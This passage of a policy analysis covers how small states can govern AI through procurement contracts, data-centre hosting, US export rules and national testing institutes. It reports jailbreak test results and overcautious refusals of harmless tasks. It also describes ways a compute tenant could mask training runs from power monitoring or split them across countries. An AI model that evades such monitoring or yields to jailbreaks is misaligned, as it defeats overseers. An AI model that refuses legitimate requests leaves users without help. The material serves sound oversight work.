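The result holds only for the version tested. GSA's contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers worse (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Patients could be using the worse version during that week. Zava argues that a buyer also needs access to the new model and time to test it, and the GSA clause provides for both. The Singaporean firm may struggle to match this, because a contractor can depend on a developer whose standard online terms are not negotiable, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. The firm might promise the ministry 30 days' warning of a change but get only two days' warning from the developer. A safer promise would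 be to stay on one version until the ministry has rerun its test, for as long as the developer keeps that version available.

Incident notice is easier, since each company can report what it sees. GSA's contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the Wiley law firm's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Logging conflicts with privacy. In its June draft, GSA asked for audit logs that track processing without recording the government's data. This protects secrets, but a hospital that wants to know why the chatbot sent a woman home needs to read what she typed. The sensible arrangement is probably for the hospital to keep the full record and the companies the redacted one.

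Only the hospital can make sure that a person decides. The firm can help by requiring the nurse to enter an opinion before the chatbot's recommendation appears, which is much harder to do without thinking than tapping "confirm".

The June draft required sellers, when a contract ended, to export data in open formats and certify in writing that they had deleted their copies. The ministry can also run its own 300 test cases on a competitor's product to see whether switching is safe.

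None of these clauses requires a developer to build a different model. GSA goes slightly further by requiring contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to give factual answers and admit uncertainty. This concerns training, but most developers would say they already do it. The June draft also barred models from refusing government requests because of a seller's discretionary policies, though GSA accepted that it could not demand retraining.

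That draft would also have required a contractor to give 30 days' notice before modifying its service to comply with any foreign law or policy. If Kenya or the EU had obtained a change to an American model, the US government would have expected advance notice.

### Evidence that the clauses prevent harm

GSA's clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, too short a time for results. The best evidence for testing before purchase comes from hospitals. In a 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Wong and colleagues checked a commercial tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At the hospital they studied, the tool missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed well below the developer's own figures. The researchers found this by comparing the tool's warnings with what happened to the patients, without having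 to examine the software's inner workings.

The study shows that a local test can find a serious fault that the seller's evidence does not reveal. It doesn't show that a procurement standard would have stopped a hospital from buying the tool, because a hospital can still buy a tool that tests poorly. A ministry could easily provide evidence on whether standards affect purchases by publishing how many products failed its test and what it bought instead.

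The case for the other clauses relies more on reasoning than on measured results. A change notice, for example, helps a ministry only if the ministry reruns its test in response.

### What the four states do

Kazakhstan comes closest to having an AI purchasing standard. *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* (Mammadov, 2026), citing the ministry, reports that AI systems in government bodies and critical sectors must meet the cybersecurity requirements for state systems. This gives a Kazakh ministry a legal reason to reject a product for poor security, but not for inaccuracy.

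Kazakhstan's health ministry could turn the country's voluntary lists of trusted high-risk systems into a procurement standard by announcing that public hospitals will buy only from them. According to Batakliev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, a system is listed after an audit by its owner or holder. Khamidullina and Greshnikov add that this audit covers the quality and legality of the training data. Before setting the standard, the ministry ought to require an outside auditor, since otherwise the seller might be auditing its own product.

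Kenya relies on general law to govern public purchases of AI. Its constitution requires public purchasing to be fair, competitive and cost-effective, and the Public Procurement and Asset Disposal Act of 2015 requires buyers to specify performance rather than design where possible. Requiring bidders' AI systems to pass a heart-attack test would fit that rule. The Data Protection Act of 2019 requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, and a hospital could ask bidders to submit one with their prices.

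Vietnam and Uzbekistan also have general procurement laws, from 2023 and 2021. These cover competition, prices and complaints, so conditions on AI have to come from other rules or from the tender. Vietnam's AI law supplies some. For example, a hospital buying a high-risk system can ask the seller for the classification file and conformity assessment that the law already requires. Uzbekistan's expert review of AI software could serve as a check before purchase if the government published criteria for it.

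### How much the money is worth

Public spending on AI is hard to measure because budgets rarely separate it from other technology. Much of this spending never reaches a model developer. For example, none of the $24 million that Uzbekistan spent on a cluster of chips went to OpenAI.

The Uzbek ministry's $50 million loan gives a rough upper limit on spending for one programme. Spread over five years, it comes to $10 million a year, or 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year. A government that bought 100,000 officials a subscription at $20 a month would spend $24 million a year, or about 0.05%. Either sum might persuade a developer to supply $5 million worth of documents, although the loan would barely be enough once the developer had paid to serve the customers. Neither is close to the $200 million needed for a change to the model.

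A threat to withhold a government contract is more credible than a threat to ban a product from the whole country. If a Kenyan ministry declines to renew a contract, it inconveniences its own officials, but millions of students can still use their chatbots. Kenya has already refused to guarantee cloud purchases for a planned data centre, so its officials can evidently refuse a large technology company.

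### Buying together

Several governments buying AI together would spend more than one buying alone. In *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern propose that Britain and Canada share procurement, standards and verification, with Britain also contributing its AI Security Institute. The three expect more bargaining power, lower costs and faster testing, and they would let allies in Asia and Europe join later. This is only a proposal, and its aim is to speed up the use of AI.

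If Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya each spent $24 million, their total would be $96 million, less than half the cost of the model change. It would take nine governments spending $24 million each to pass $200 million.

Large buyers tend to use their bargaining power to get lower prices. GSA's central agreement with OpenAI, for example, gives federal agencies discounted access to ChatGPT models for 27 months (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). A finance minister will usually prefer a 20% discount to a longer notice period, and a developer that has given the discount would lose less revenue if the state stopped buying.

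Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines jointly through the Pan American Health Organization since the late 1970s, generally at one price for every member. Vaccines suit joint purchasing better than chatbots do, because a measles vaccine works the same way in every country and doesn't change every few months.

Small states may benefit more from sharing contract wording than from pooling their money. If nine ministries use the same change-notice clause, a seller's lawyers only have to read it once. Development banks could spread such a clause quickly, since a ministry that spends a World Bank loan already has to follow the Bank's purchasing rules.

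### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department has far more to spend than any of these ministries, but in 2026 it failed to get the contract terms it wanted from Anthropic. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The Pentagon set a deadline and threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, Tom's Hardware reported. The contract was worth four times the Uzbek ministry's entire loan, but Anthropic let the deadline pass.

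Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts have split because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s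 Case Next?*). Morse expects the court to grant the request.

The break-even calculation does not predict this. A developer that only compared revenue with the cost of complying would have signed, unless it thought giving way would do it more harm by driving away staff, damaging its reputation or inviting further demands. A small state should expect some developers to refuse whatever they are offered.

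Procurement can work against safety as easily as for it. In this case, the buyer wanted fewer limits on the model and the seller wanted to keep them. OpenAI did accept "all lawful use" wording. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that this wording restricts very little, because the relevant laws have wide loopholes and the department can rewrite many of the rules itself. A contract clause requiring the seller to comply with national law is similarly weak in countries with little law on AI.

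*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered part of the contract. Every government that rents a model faces the risk that its supplier will change it. The Pentagon could turn to another American company under American law, but a ministry in Astana has only foreign frontier suppliers to choose from.

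### When there is no seller

A ministry can avoid depending on a foreign provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Nobody abroad can then alter that copy or switch it off. But the ministry may have no supplier to sign a contract with, and a developer that earns no money from the ministry has no financial reason to meet its requests.

GSA ran into this problem while drafting its clause. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called it unworkable to pass duties on to the developers of open-weight models, who may not know that a government is using their work. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, so they don't apply to a developer that publishes a model but never sees the data.

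GSA kept one distinction, between fully open models, which come with their training code and data, and open-weight models, which do not. Contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, but they get no such exemption for open-weight models, presumably because inspectors can examine how a fully open model was made.

If the Singaporean firm builds the triage chatbot on an open-weight model, it takes over most of what the developer would have done:

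- It tests the model itself, including for dangerous answers, since whoever last modified the model may have removed the original safety tuning.
- It records exactly which version it installed, using a digital fingerprint of the file, and tells the ministry before replacing it.
- It adds the filters that a developer would normally run on its own servers.
- It watches for flaws that other users discover, because no developer is obliged to send a warning.

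Data location and exit become easy, because the ministry can keep both the records and the model.

Sometimes no firm is involved. If engineers in a health ministry download a model and connect it to the hospital tablets, no purchase has taken place, so the procurement standard does not apply unless the ministry extends it to software that costs nothing. The ministry then has to run the 300 cases itself and name the official who can turn the chatbot off.

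## Compute hosting: data centres on a state's own territory

Compute hosting means having large data centres with AI chips on a state's territory, whoever owns or uses them. Kazakhstan, for example, wants to install 100,000 AI chips in a coal-mining region and rent their use to foreign companies. A health ministry can run its own open-weight model on a few machines in a server room, but developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips at once. A host state might therefore one day have such a training run inside its borders. It could then cut the power, which no deployment rule or procurement clause allows a state to do.

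### Who can see and stop what

Six parties have some control over a hosted data centre. The table uses the planned campus at Ekibastuz in north-eastern Kazakhstan as an example. The main partner there is Firebird, an American company that builds AI data centres.

| Party | At Ekibastuz | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Kazakhstan | The site, imports, electricity supply | Permits, power, entry of staff |
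| Owner of the chips | Firebird's local venture | Who the tenants are and how many chips each rents | New tenants, and existing ones if the contract allows |
| Operator of the site | Kazakhtelecom | Power, heat and volume of network traffic | Power, cooling and connection |
| Tenant | Foreign companies, so far unnamed | Everything about its own work | Its own work, which it can also move |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Orders and requests for repair | Future deliveries, updates and support |
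| Exporting government | United States | Licence applications and required reports | Deliveries, and some uses of chips already there |

Kazakhstan's AI deal with Firebird separates owner from operator, with a Firebird subsidiary financing the computing and Kazakhtelecom supplying power, cooling and connectivity, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. Because Kazakhtelecom is state-run, Kazakhstan has more control than it would have over a wholly private site.

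This control is crude, though. Kazakhtelecom could switch off a hall, but it couldn't read what a tenant computes there if the tenant encrypts its data, as any developer with a valuable model would. Electricity use gives a rough clue to whether the tenant is training a model or running one for users. During training, thousands of chips work through the same step together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Chips that answer users' questions draw power less regularly, and their use varies between busy and quiet hours. A tenant could hide the training pattern by giving the chips useless work during the pauses, and Nvidia's newer systems already smooth out the swings to protect the grid.

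### The American licence

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them wherever they go because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who needs a licence. Its rules changed on 19 November 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam have long been in D:1, which lists countries of national security concern. Kenya is in none of these groups, and the new rule dropped the worldwide licence requirement left over from the Biden administration. A company equipping a data centre near Nairobi would therefore need much less approval from Washington than one building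 in Kazakhstan.

The new rule also covers the use of chips after they arrive. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had treated remote computing as outside its controls since 2009. Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore often rent them in a third country. Now a licence is required if a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country (one under an American arms embargo, such as China).

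"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips does about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 40,000 points, so the limit is about 300 chips. At a realistic pace those 300 chips would need 14 years to reach 10^26 operations. The American limit is thus far below anything that could train a frontier model, and a Chinese customer of even moderate size would exceed it. (Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt.)

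The duty continues after delivery, so if a data centre takes on such a customer two years after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must get a licence then. Sites that already had such customers must get one within 90 days of the rule taking effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil already need licences because the Bureau thinks chips are too likely to leak from there, although it exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting duties.

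Licences can carry further conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found in February that the administration was applying customer checks case by case and had promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for approvals in the Middle East. Data centres can also apply for advance approval. The August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile called for applicants to have credible plans on physical, cyber and staff security and on human rights, and no ties to foreign armed forces or military intelligence. These conditions concern who uses the chips and who might steal them, so an American tenant could meet them all without testing its model.

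The location of chips has to be checked separately, because smugglers can truck a server across a border after the inspectors leave. In 2025, some members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for chips, and Nvidia has built optional software that could provide it. To check a chip's location, a trusted server in Astana sends it a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, an answer that comes back within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Ekibastuz would pass, but one in Beijing, more than 3,000 kilometres away, could not. The check cannot reveal who is using the chip over the internet, which the November rule tries to address.

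A country's place in the US export control system depends more on decisions in Washington than on changes to its own laws. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to the favoured group A:5, and the next administration could reverse the move.

### What Kazakhstan has signed

Kazakhstan's Prime Minister Bektenov hosted the signing with Firebird and Nvidia on 15 June 2026. The government's *Data Center Valley* announces $10 billion of agreements, 100,000 chips and at least $3 billion a year in export revenue. It lists two documents: a cooperation agreement between the AI ministry and Firebird, which sets up a framework and a laboratory in Astana, and a binding term sheet (a short agreement on the main points of a deal) between Kazakhtelecom and Firebird. It mentions no safety duties for Firebird or its tenants.

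Nvidia sells the chips and helps with the design, but it is not financing the campus. The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* describes the $10 billion as a potential total. The first phase is firmer, at about $5 billion for a 125-megawatt site, including $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom. A week after the signing, the parties were still discussing how to spend the other $5 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan and U.S. AI Companies Sign Agreements Worth $10 Billion* (2026).

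Officials have given different accounts of what will open first. Bektenov told parliament in June that a 125-megawatt centre would start in the first half of 2027, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Data Center Valley Attracts Firebird and NVIDIA Partnership* (2026). The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region* gives June 2027 as the opening date for a first facility of 50 megawatts, with more to follow as clients confirm demand. ServerNews' *Firebird AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* (2026) lists three centres totalling 304 megawatts in the first stage. These figures may describe parts of one plan, but only the 50-megawatt facility has excavators on site.

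The project also has its export licence. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Emerges as Firebird AI Market With Data Center Valley Project*, reports an authorisation from the American Bureau. AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weak source, puts the number of chips at 45,000. That is plausible, since 45,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts. If it is right, the other 55,000 chips in the plan still need US approval.

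The later stages of Kazakhstan's Data Center Valley project so far consist mostly of preliminary agreements. Telecompaper's *Kazakhstan signs data centre deals with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid, Firebird* reports such agreements for another 480 megawatts. A memorandum with Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, records a "shared intention to cooperate", according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Trilateral Memorandum of Understanding Signed to Advance Data Center Valley Project*.

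### How long a training run would take

Whether Ekibastuz could matter for frontier development depends on the number of chips, their speed and the electricity they need. A Blackwell chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 30% of that on average, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, 100,000 chips perform 100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 7.5 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take 1.33 million seconds, or a little over 15 days.

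A 125-megawatt site could not power 100,000 chips. Firebird's first Armenian site has 6,144 Nvidia B200 chips on 15 megawatts, according to The Next Web, or about 2.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, networking and other equipment. At that rate, 125 megawatts would run about 51,000 chips, and 100,000 chips would need about 244 megawatts. The newer Vera Rubin chips in the plan draw more power, so fewer would fit, though each performs more computation.

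| Site or plan | Chips | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| DataVolt's 12 MW site in Tashkent, if it held only AI chips | about 4,900 | about 310 days |
| Ekibastuz, first 50 MW facility | about 20,500 | about 75 days |
| Ekibastuz, reported export licence | 45,000 | about 34 days |
| Ekibastuz, 125 MW | about 51,000 | about 30 days |
| Ekibastuz, full June 2026 plan | 100,000 | about 15 days |

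These times assume that one tenant rents every chip and uses them all for a single run. They also understate what a leading developer would need today, because the largest models have already passed the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. A run of 10^27 operations would take the 125-megawatt campus ten months. Still, if Kazakhstan builds even half of what it has announced, it will have enough computing power in the country to train a model that counts as frontier under California's law.

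It is unclear whether anyone intends to train AI models at the campus. Kazakhtelecom's chairman says Firebird already has service agreements with "major global players", but he does not name them or say what the agreements are for. A tenant might use the campus only to run chatbots for users in Asia, which would give Kazakhstan some control over deployment but none over development.

### Uzbekistan, Kenya and Vietnam

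Uzbekistan is building on a smaller scale. Besides the Tashkent project of DataVolt, a Saudi company, the government plans a large data centre in the western region of Karakalpakstan. The $24 million that the state has spent on its own cluster probably bought at most 600 advanced chips at about $40,000 each, and fewer after the cost of the surrounding equipment. The government owns these chips, so it can see everything that runs on them. It could use them to run useful tests on a diagnostic tool, but 600 chips would take about seven years to perform 10^26 operations.

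Kenya's main data centre project has stalled. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion investment in May 2024, with a data centre running on geothermal power from the Rift Valley. One explanation for the delay is the grid's capacity. The plan was to start at about 100 megawatts and eventually reach a gigawatt, in a country whose peak demand is a little over two gigawatts. The other explanation is that the companies wanted the government to guarantee that it would buy a certain amount of the data centre's capacity, and the government declined.

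Both explanations can be true, and they call for different remedies. New power lines would not resolve the issue of the guarantee, and with a guarantee in place, taxpayers would have had to pay for capacity that might not have had the power to run. If the guarantee had covered a tenth of the investment each year, Kenya would have owed $100 million annually, about twice the Uzbek ministry's whole AI loan. Most commitments in hosting agreements are promises by the state to the investor on land, power, tax and purchases.

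In Vietnam, domestic companies lead. FPT, a technology company, announced a $200 million "AI factory" using Nvidia chips in April 2024, and Viettel, an army-owned telecoms group, began building a data centre of up to 140 megawatts near Ho Chi Minh City a year later. A state that owns the operator can set rules for tenants by instructing the management, without a new law. Army ownership may be a disadvantage, though, because an operator with military ties would struggle to meet the American conditions for advance approval.

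### What a host can promise

Identity checks are the easiest place to start. The host would require the operator to establish who each large tenant is, who owns it and who pays, and to keep the records for inspectors, much as a bank does for a large depositor. An outsider could notice a breach if, for example, a sanctioned company turned up among the tenants. The main limitation is that the American rule already requires such checks for Chinese ownership, so a Kazakh rule that copied it would fail the counterfactual test. It would add something only if it covered other customers, such as a criminal group that rents chips through a shell company to run cyberattacks.

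A host could also require reports of large training runs. The law should count chip-hours, because operators already use them to bill customers. Under the assumptions above, 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, is about 3.7 million chip-hours. All 51,000 chips at Ekibastuz would reach that in three days, and a tenant with a tenth of them would reach it in a month by running a popular chatbot, even without training a model. The tenant would therefore have to declare whether the chips were training a model, and the operator could compare the declaration with the power and traffic records. A developer could still split a run between two countries so that neither saw all of it. The American rule treats networked sites as one for this reason, and a host could also ask tenants to count linked sites.

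The host, the tenant and the US government all want the site protected against theft. A thief could carry a trained model away on a few hard drives and get the benefit of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The host could require yearly break-in tests by an outside company and publish whether the site passed. Developers would also worry about the host's own intelligence service. To make a credible promise, Kazakhstan would have to name the court that must approve any official's access to a tenant's machines.

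Kazakhstan's government is preparing a "data embassy" project that would let foreign states store data in the country under their own law. This is sensible for a government that wants a backup abroad, but if Kazakhstan extended the same terms to commercial tenants, it would give up its right to inspect their facilities. A host state needs to settle inspection rights before it writes the leases.

The amount of inspection needed depends on what the inspectors want to know. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a draft international agreement with one of the more thorough inspection schemes. The agreement would also restrict AI development. Monitoring would begin at computing power equal to 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or about seven Blackwells, compared with roughly 300 Blackwells in the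 American rule. The possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-evident cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, and declarations of what each computing job is for.

Inspectors could check a declaration by repeating part of the work. The tenant saves a copy of the model at two points in training, along with the data and settings it used in between. An inspector repeats those steps on separate machines, starting from the first copy, and checks whether the result matches the second. If it does, the chips did what the tenant said during that time, and the inspector can compare the hours this accounts for with the total. If Ekibastuz earned the forecast $3 billion a year from 100,000 chips, an hour on one chip would cost about $3.40 and a run of 10^26 operations about $127 million. Repeating 1% of the run would cost $1.3 million, which is affordable. The inspector also needs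 the developer's code and training data, which would be harder to get, because no commercial tenant would hand these to a Kazakh ministry while other countries offered chips without asking for them.

The power to suspend a tenant needs a named official, a list of triggers and a deadline. For instance, the AI minister could order the operator to disconnect a tenant within 24 hours if a stolen model was running on its chips or if the tenant refused an identity check. Kazakhtelecom already controls the electricity and the connection, so carrying out the order would cost almost nothing, though losing the tenant afterwards might cost a great deal.

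Kazakhstan could also promise to reserve 1% of the 125-megawatt campus, about 500 chips, for universities and public bodies that test AI systems. At the forecast rent, this would cost only $15 million a year in lost income.

### How much leverage a host has

Suppose a single developer rents the whole 125-megawatt campus for about $1.5 billion a year, at the forecast rates, and equivalent chips would cost 10% more elsewhere. Moving would cost the developer about $150 million a year, so a safety duty could cost it up to that much before it left. That is about three times the $50 million at stake in the earlier example of a small market. The advantage over the small market shrinks quickly if five tenants share the site, or if chips are just as cheap in the next country.

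Moving a training run takes very little time. Developers save copies of a model throughout training in case machines fail. Even a complete 20-terabyte copy, with everything needed to resume, would cross a 100-gigabit connection in under half an hour. If Kazakhstan cut the power during a run, the developer would lose the work done since the last saved copy and could continue wherever it had other chips.

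A host state's threat to cut off compute could work because the developer might not have other chips to use. Data centres with enough electricity are scarce, the large ones fill up before they open, and new ones take time to build. President Tokayev announced the Ekibastuz project in January 2026, and the first hall should open in June 2027, about 17 months later. A developer in the last weeks before a release would concede a lot to avoid such a delay, so a host's threat would be most effective during a run that the developer could not easily move.

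Firebird's record weakens this reply. The company says it built its Armenian site in about six months, and it plans to have more than 70,000 chips there by the end of 2027. A tenant unhappy with Kazakh rules might ask Firebird for space in Armenia instead. The two governments could prevent that by writing the same duties into both sets of leases, which would take much less coordination than getting nine ministries to agree.

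The United States has a stronger position than either host because it can refuse to supply more AI chips. Chips age quickly, and a data centre without new ones loses its best customers within a few years. If a Kazakh rule annoyed an American developer, Washington could therefore raise it when reviewing the next licence application. Washington would probably welcome identity checks and security tests. It might object to compulsory reports on American training runs, because Kazakhstan, which has close ties to Moscow and Beijing, would learn what American companies were building.

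The host also has the most to lose from a dispute. Kazakhtelecom will spend its $1 billion on concrete, cooling and cables that nobody can move. At the forecast rents, an empty 125-megawatt campus would lose about $4 million a day, or nearly $400 million over a 90-day suspension. A tenant that knows this will doubt that the government would use its power to suspend for anything short of an emergency.

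A state can set rules more easily before it signs a hosting agreement, when it has spent little and can still turn the investor away. After signing, new duties look like a change of terms, and foreign investors can often take a state to international arbitration over that. Kazakhstan has signed a binding term sheet for the first 125 megawatts, although the detailed contracts may still leave some room for new rules. The agreements for the next 480 megawatts are preliminary, so the government can still write identity checks, reporting and a power of suspension into the lease.

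## Testing models and reporting incidents

Even if a host state knows who rents its chips, someone has to test the models trained on them to find out how they behave. An evaluation body is a public institute that does this testing, and many countries call theirs an AI safety or security institute. Its staff choose a question, such as whether a chatbot will help a fraudster write to a victim in Swahili, then write a few hundred prompts, send them to the model, judge the answers and publish the results. A state also needs an incident register to learn about failures that no tester anticipated.

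### What testers can get access to

| Access | What testers can do | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Ask questions as a user would, with the developer's filters on | Anyone in a country where the developer offers it |
| The developer's interface for programmers | Send thousands of prompts automatically and change the model's instructions | Anyone the developer accepts as a paying customer |
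| A downloaded open-weight model | Repeat the same test years later and study the model's internal workings | Anyone with enough chips |
| A version not yet released | Find faults while the developer can still delay the release | Institutes that the developer chooses |

A small state can usually get the first three, but only the fourth lets testers influence the decision to release a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to an unreleased version or to the internals of a proprietary model. The projects' evidence therefore came after the developer had decided to release the model.

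In spring 2026, Anthropic gave limited early access to Claude Mythos Preview to 12 partners, more than 40 unnamed organisations, US agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The institute published an evaluation in April. Anthropic offered the EU access after talks. The paper names no African or Central Asian government among those with access.

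### The International Network

Kenya's one advantage over the other three states is its membership in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya joined at the launch in San Francisco in November 2024, when the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

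The members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

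Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam are not members, and none appears to have a public institute that tests frontier models. Their nearest equivalents check individual products. Uzbekistan's AI centre is supposed to review AI software, and Vietnam's registered assessment bodies certify some high-risk systems.

### The joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024, which included results for Swahili and Yoruba. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing those results.

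Kenya took part in the second test, which the Network summarised in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages, including Swahili. They collected 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Members translated the prompts or checked machine translations. Singapore ran the tests, a third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language judged them again.

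The human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm, so a ministry's choice of model could matter more than its choice of language. Results were worst for jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the Swahili attempts. Some answers began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

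The third test, published in July 2025, covered agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The two agents tested passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

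Those figures reflect more than dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English failed because of such execution problems. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

Neither report records a change to any model after the tests. The tests were meant to improve testing methods, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against using the second one to judge whether a model is fit for release. Vij and colleagues offer lessons for developers but do not reveal which model got which score, so readers cannot check whether Mistral or Google fixed the faults. Any fixes would not change copies that people had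 already downloaded.

Kenya's role grew from judging answers in the first test to writing tasks in the second. But Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in either, so its institute may not be able to repeat the tests alone. There is also no record that Canada, a much richer member, ran a model. Adan and colleagues say that whether either country chose its role cannot be determined from the records.

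### Why local testers do better

A developer can hire Swahili speakers, but has little commercial reason to hire many. Automated judges are a poor substitute. In the second test, the judge model marked an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. In the third, the two judge models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

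Local testers also know local law and crime. Canada's testers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. A Kazakh test set includes a question about whether a job that pays for the use of one's bank card is legal. Such offers are a common way to recruit people to launder money. A Kazakh teenager might well receive one, and a translated American test could easily leave the question out.

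That prompt comes from *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 5,717 prompts written in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001. Not every answer was a failure, because many of the prompts ask for help and should be answered, including one in which a child asks whom to tell about self-harm. The team also detected refusals by keyword and did not run the English versions for comparison. The 8.8% refusal rate on racist content is more worrying, although some of those prompts are innocent questions too.

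For Vietnamese, the best evidence concerns safety filters, the separate models that screen prompts and answers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters in seven Southeast Asian languages, including Vietnamese. On a scale where 100 means the filter perfectly separates harmful from harmless text, the models scored 5 to 6 points lower on average than in English. The loss depends heavily on the filter; on general prompts, GPT-4o lost 2.6 points and a small version of Meta's Llama Guard lost 8.5. A Vietnamese hospital that chose a small filter to save money might therefore get much weaker protection than it would expect from the filter's English scores.

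Much less test material exists for Uzbek. Zaghouani and colleagues describe a persistent shortage for Central Asia's Turkic languages, so even a small Uzbek test set would be useful.

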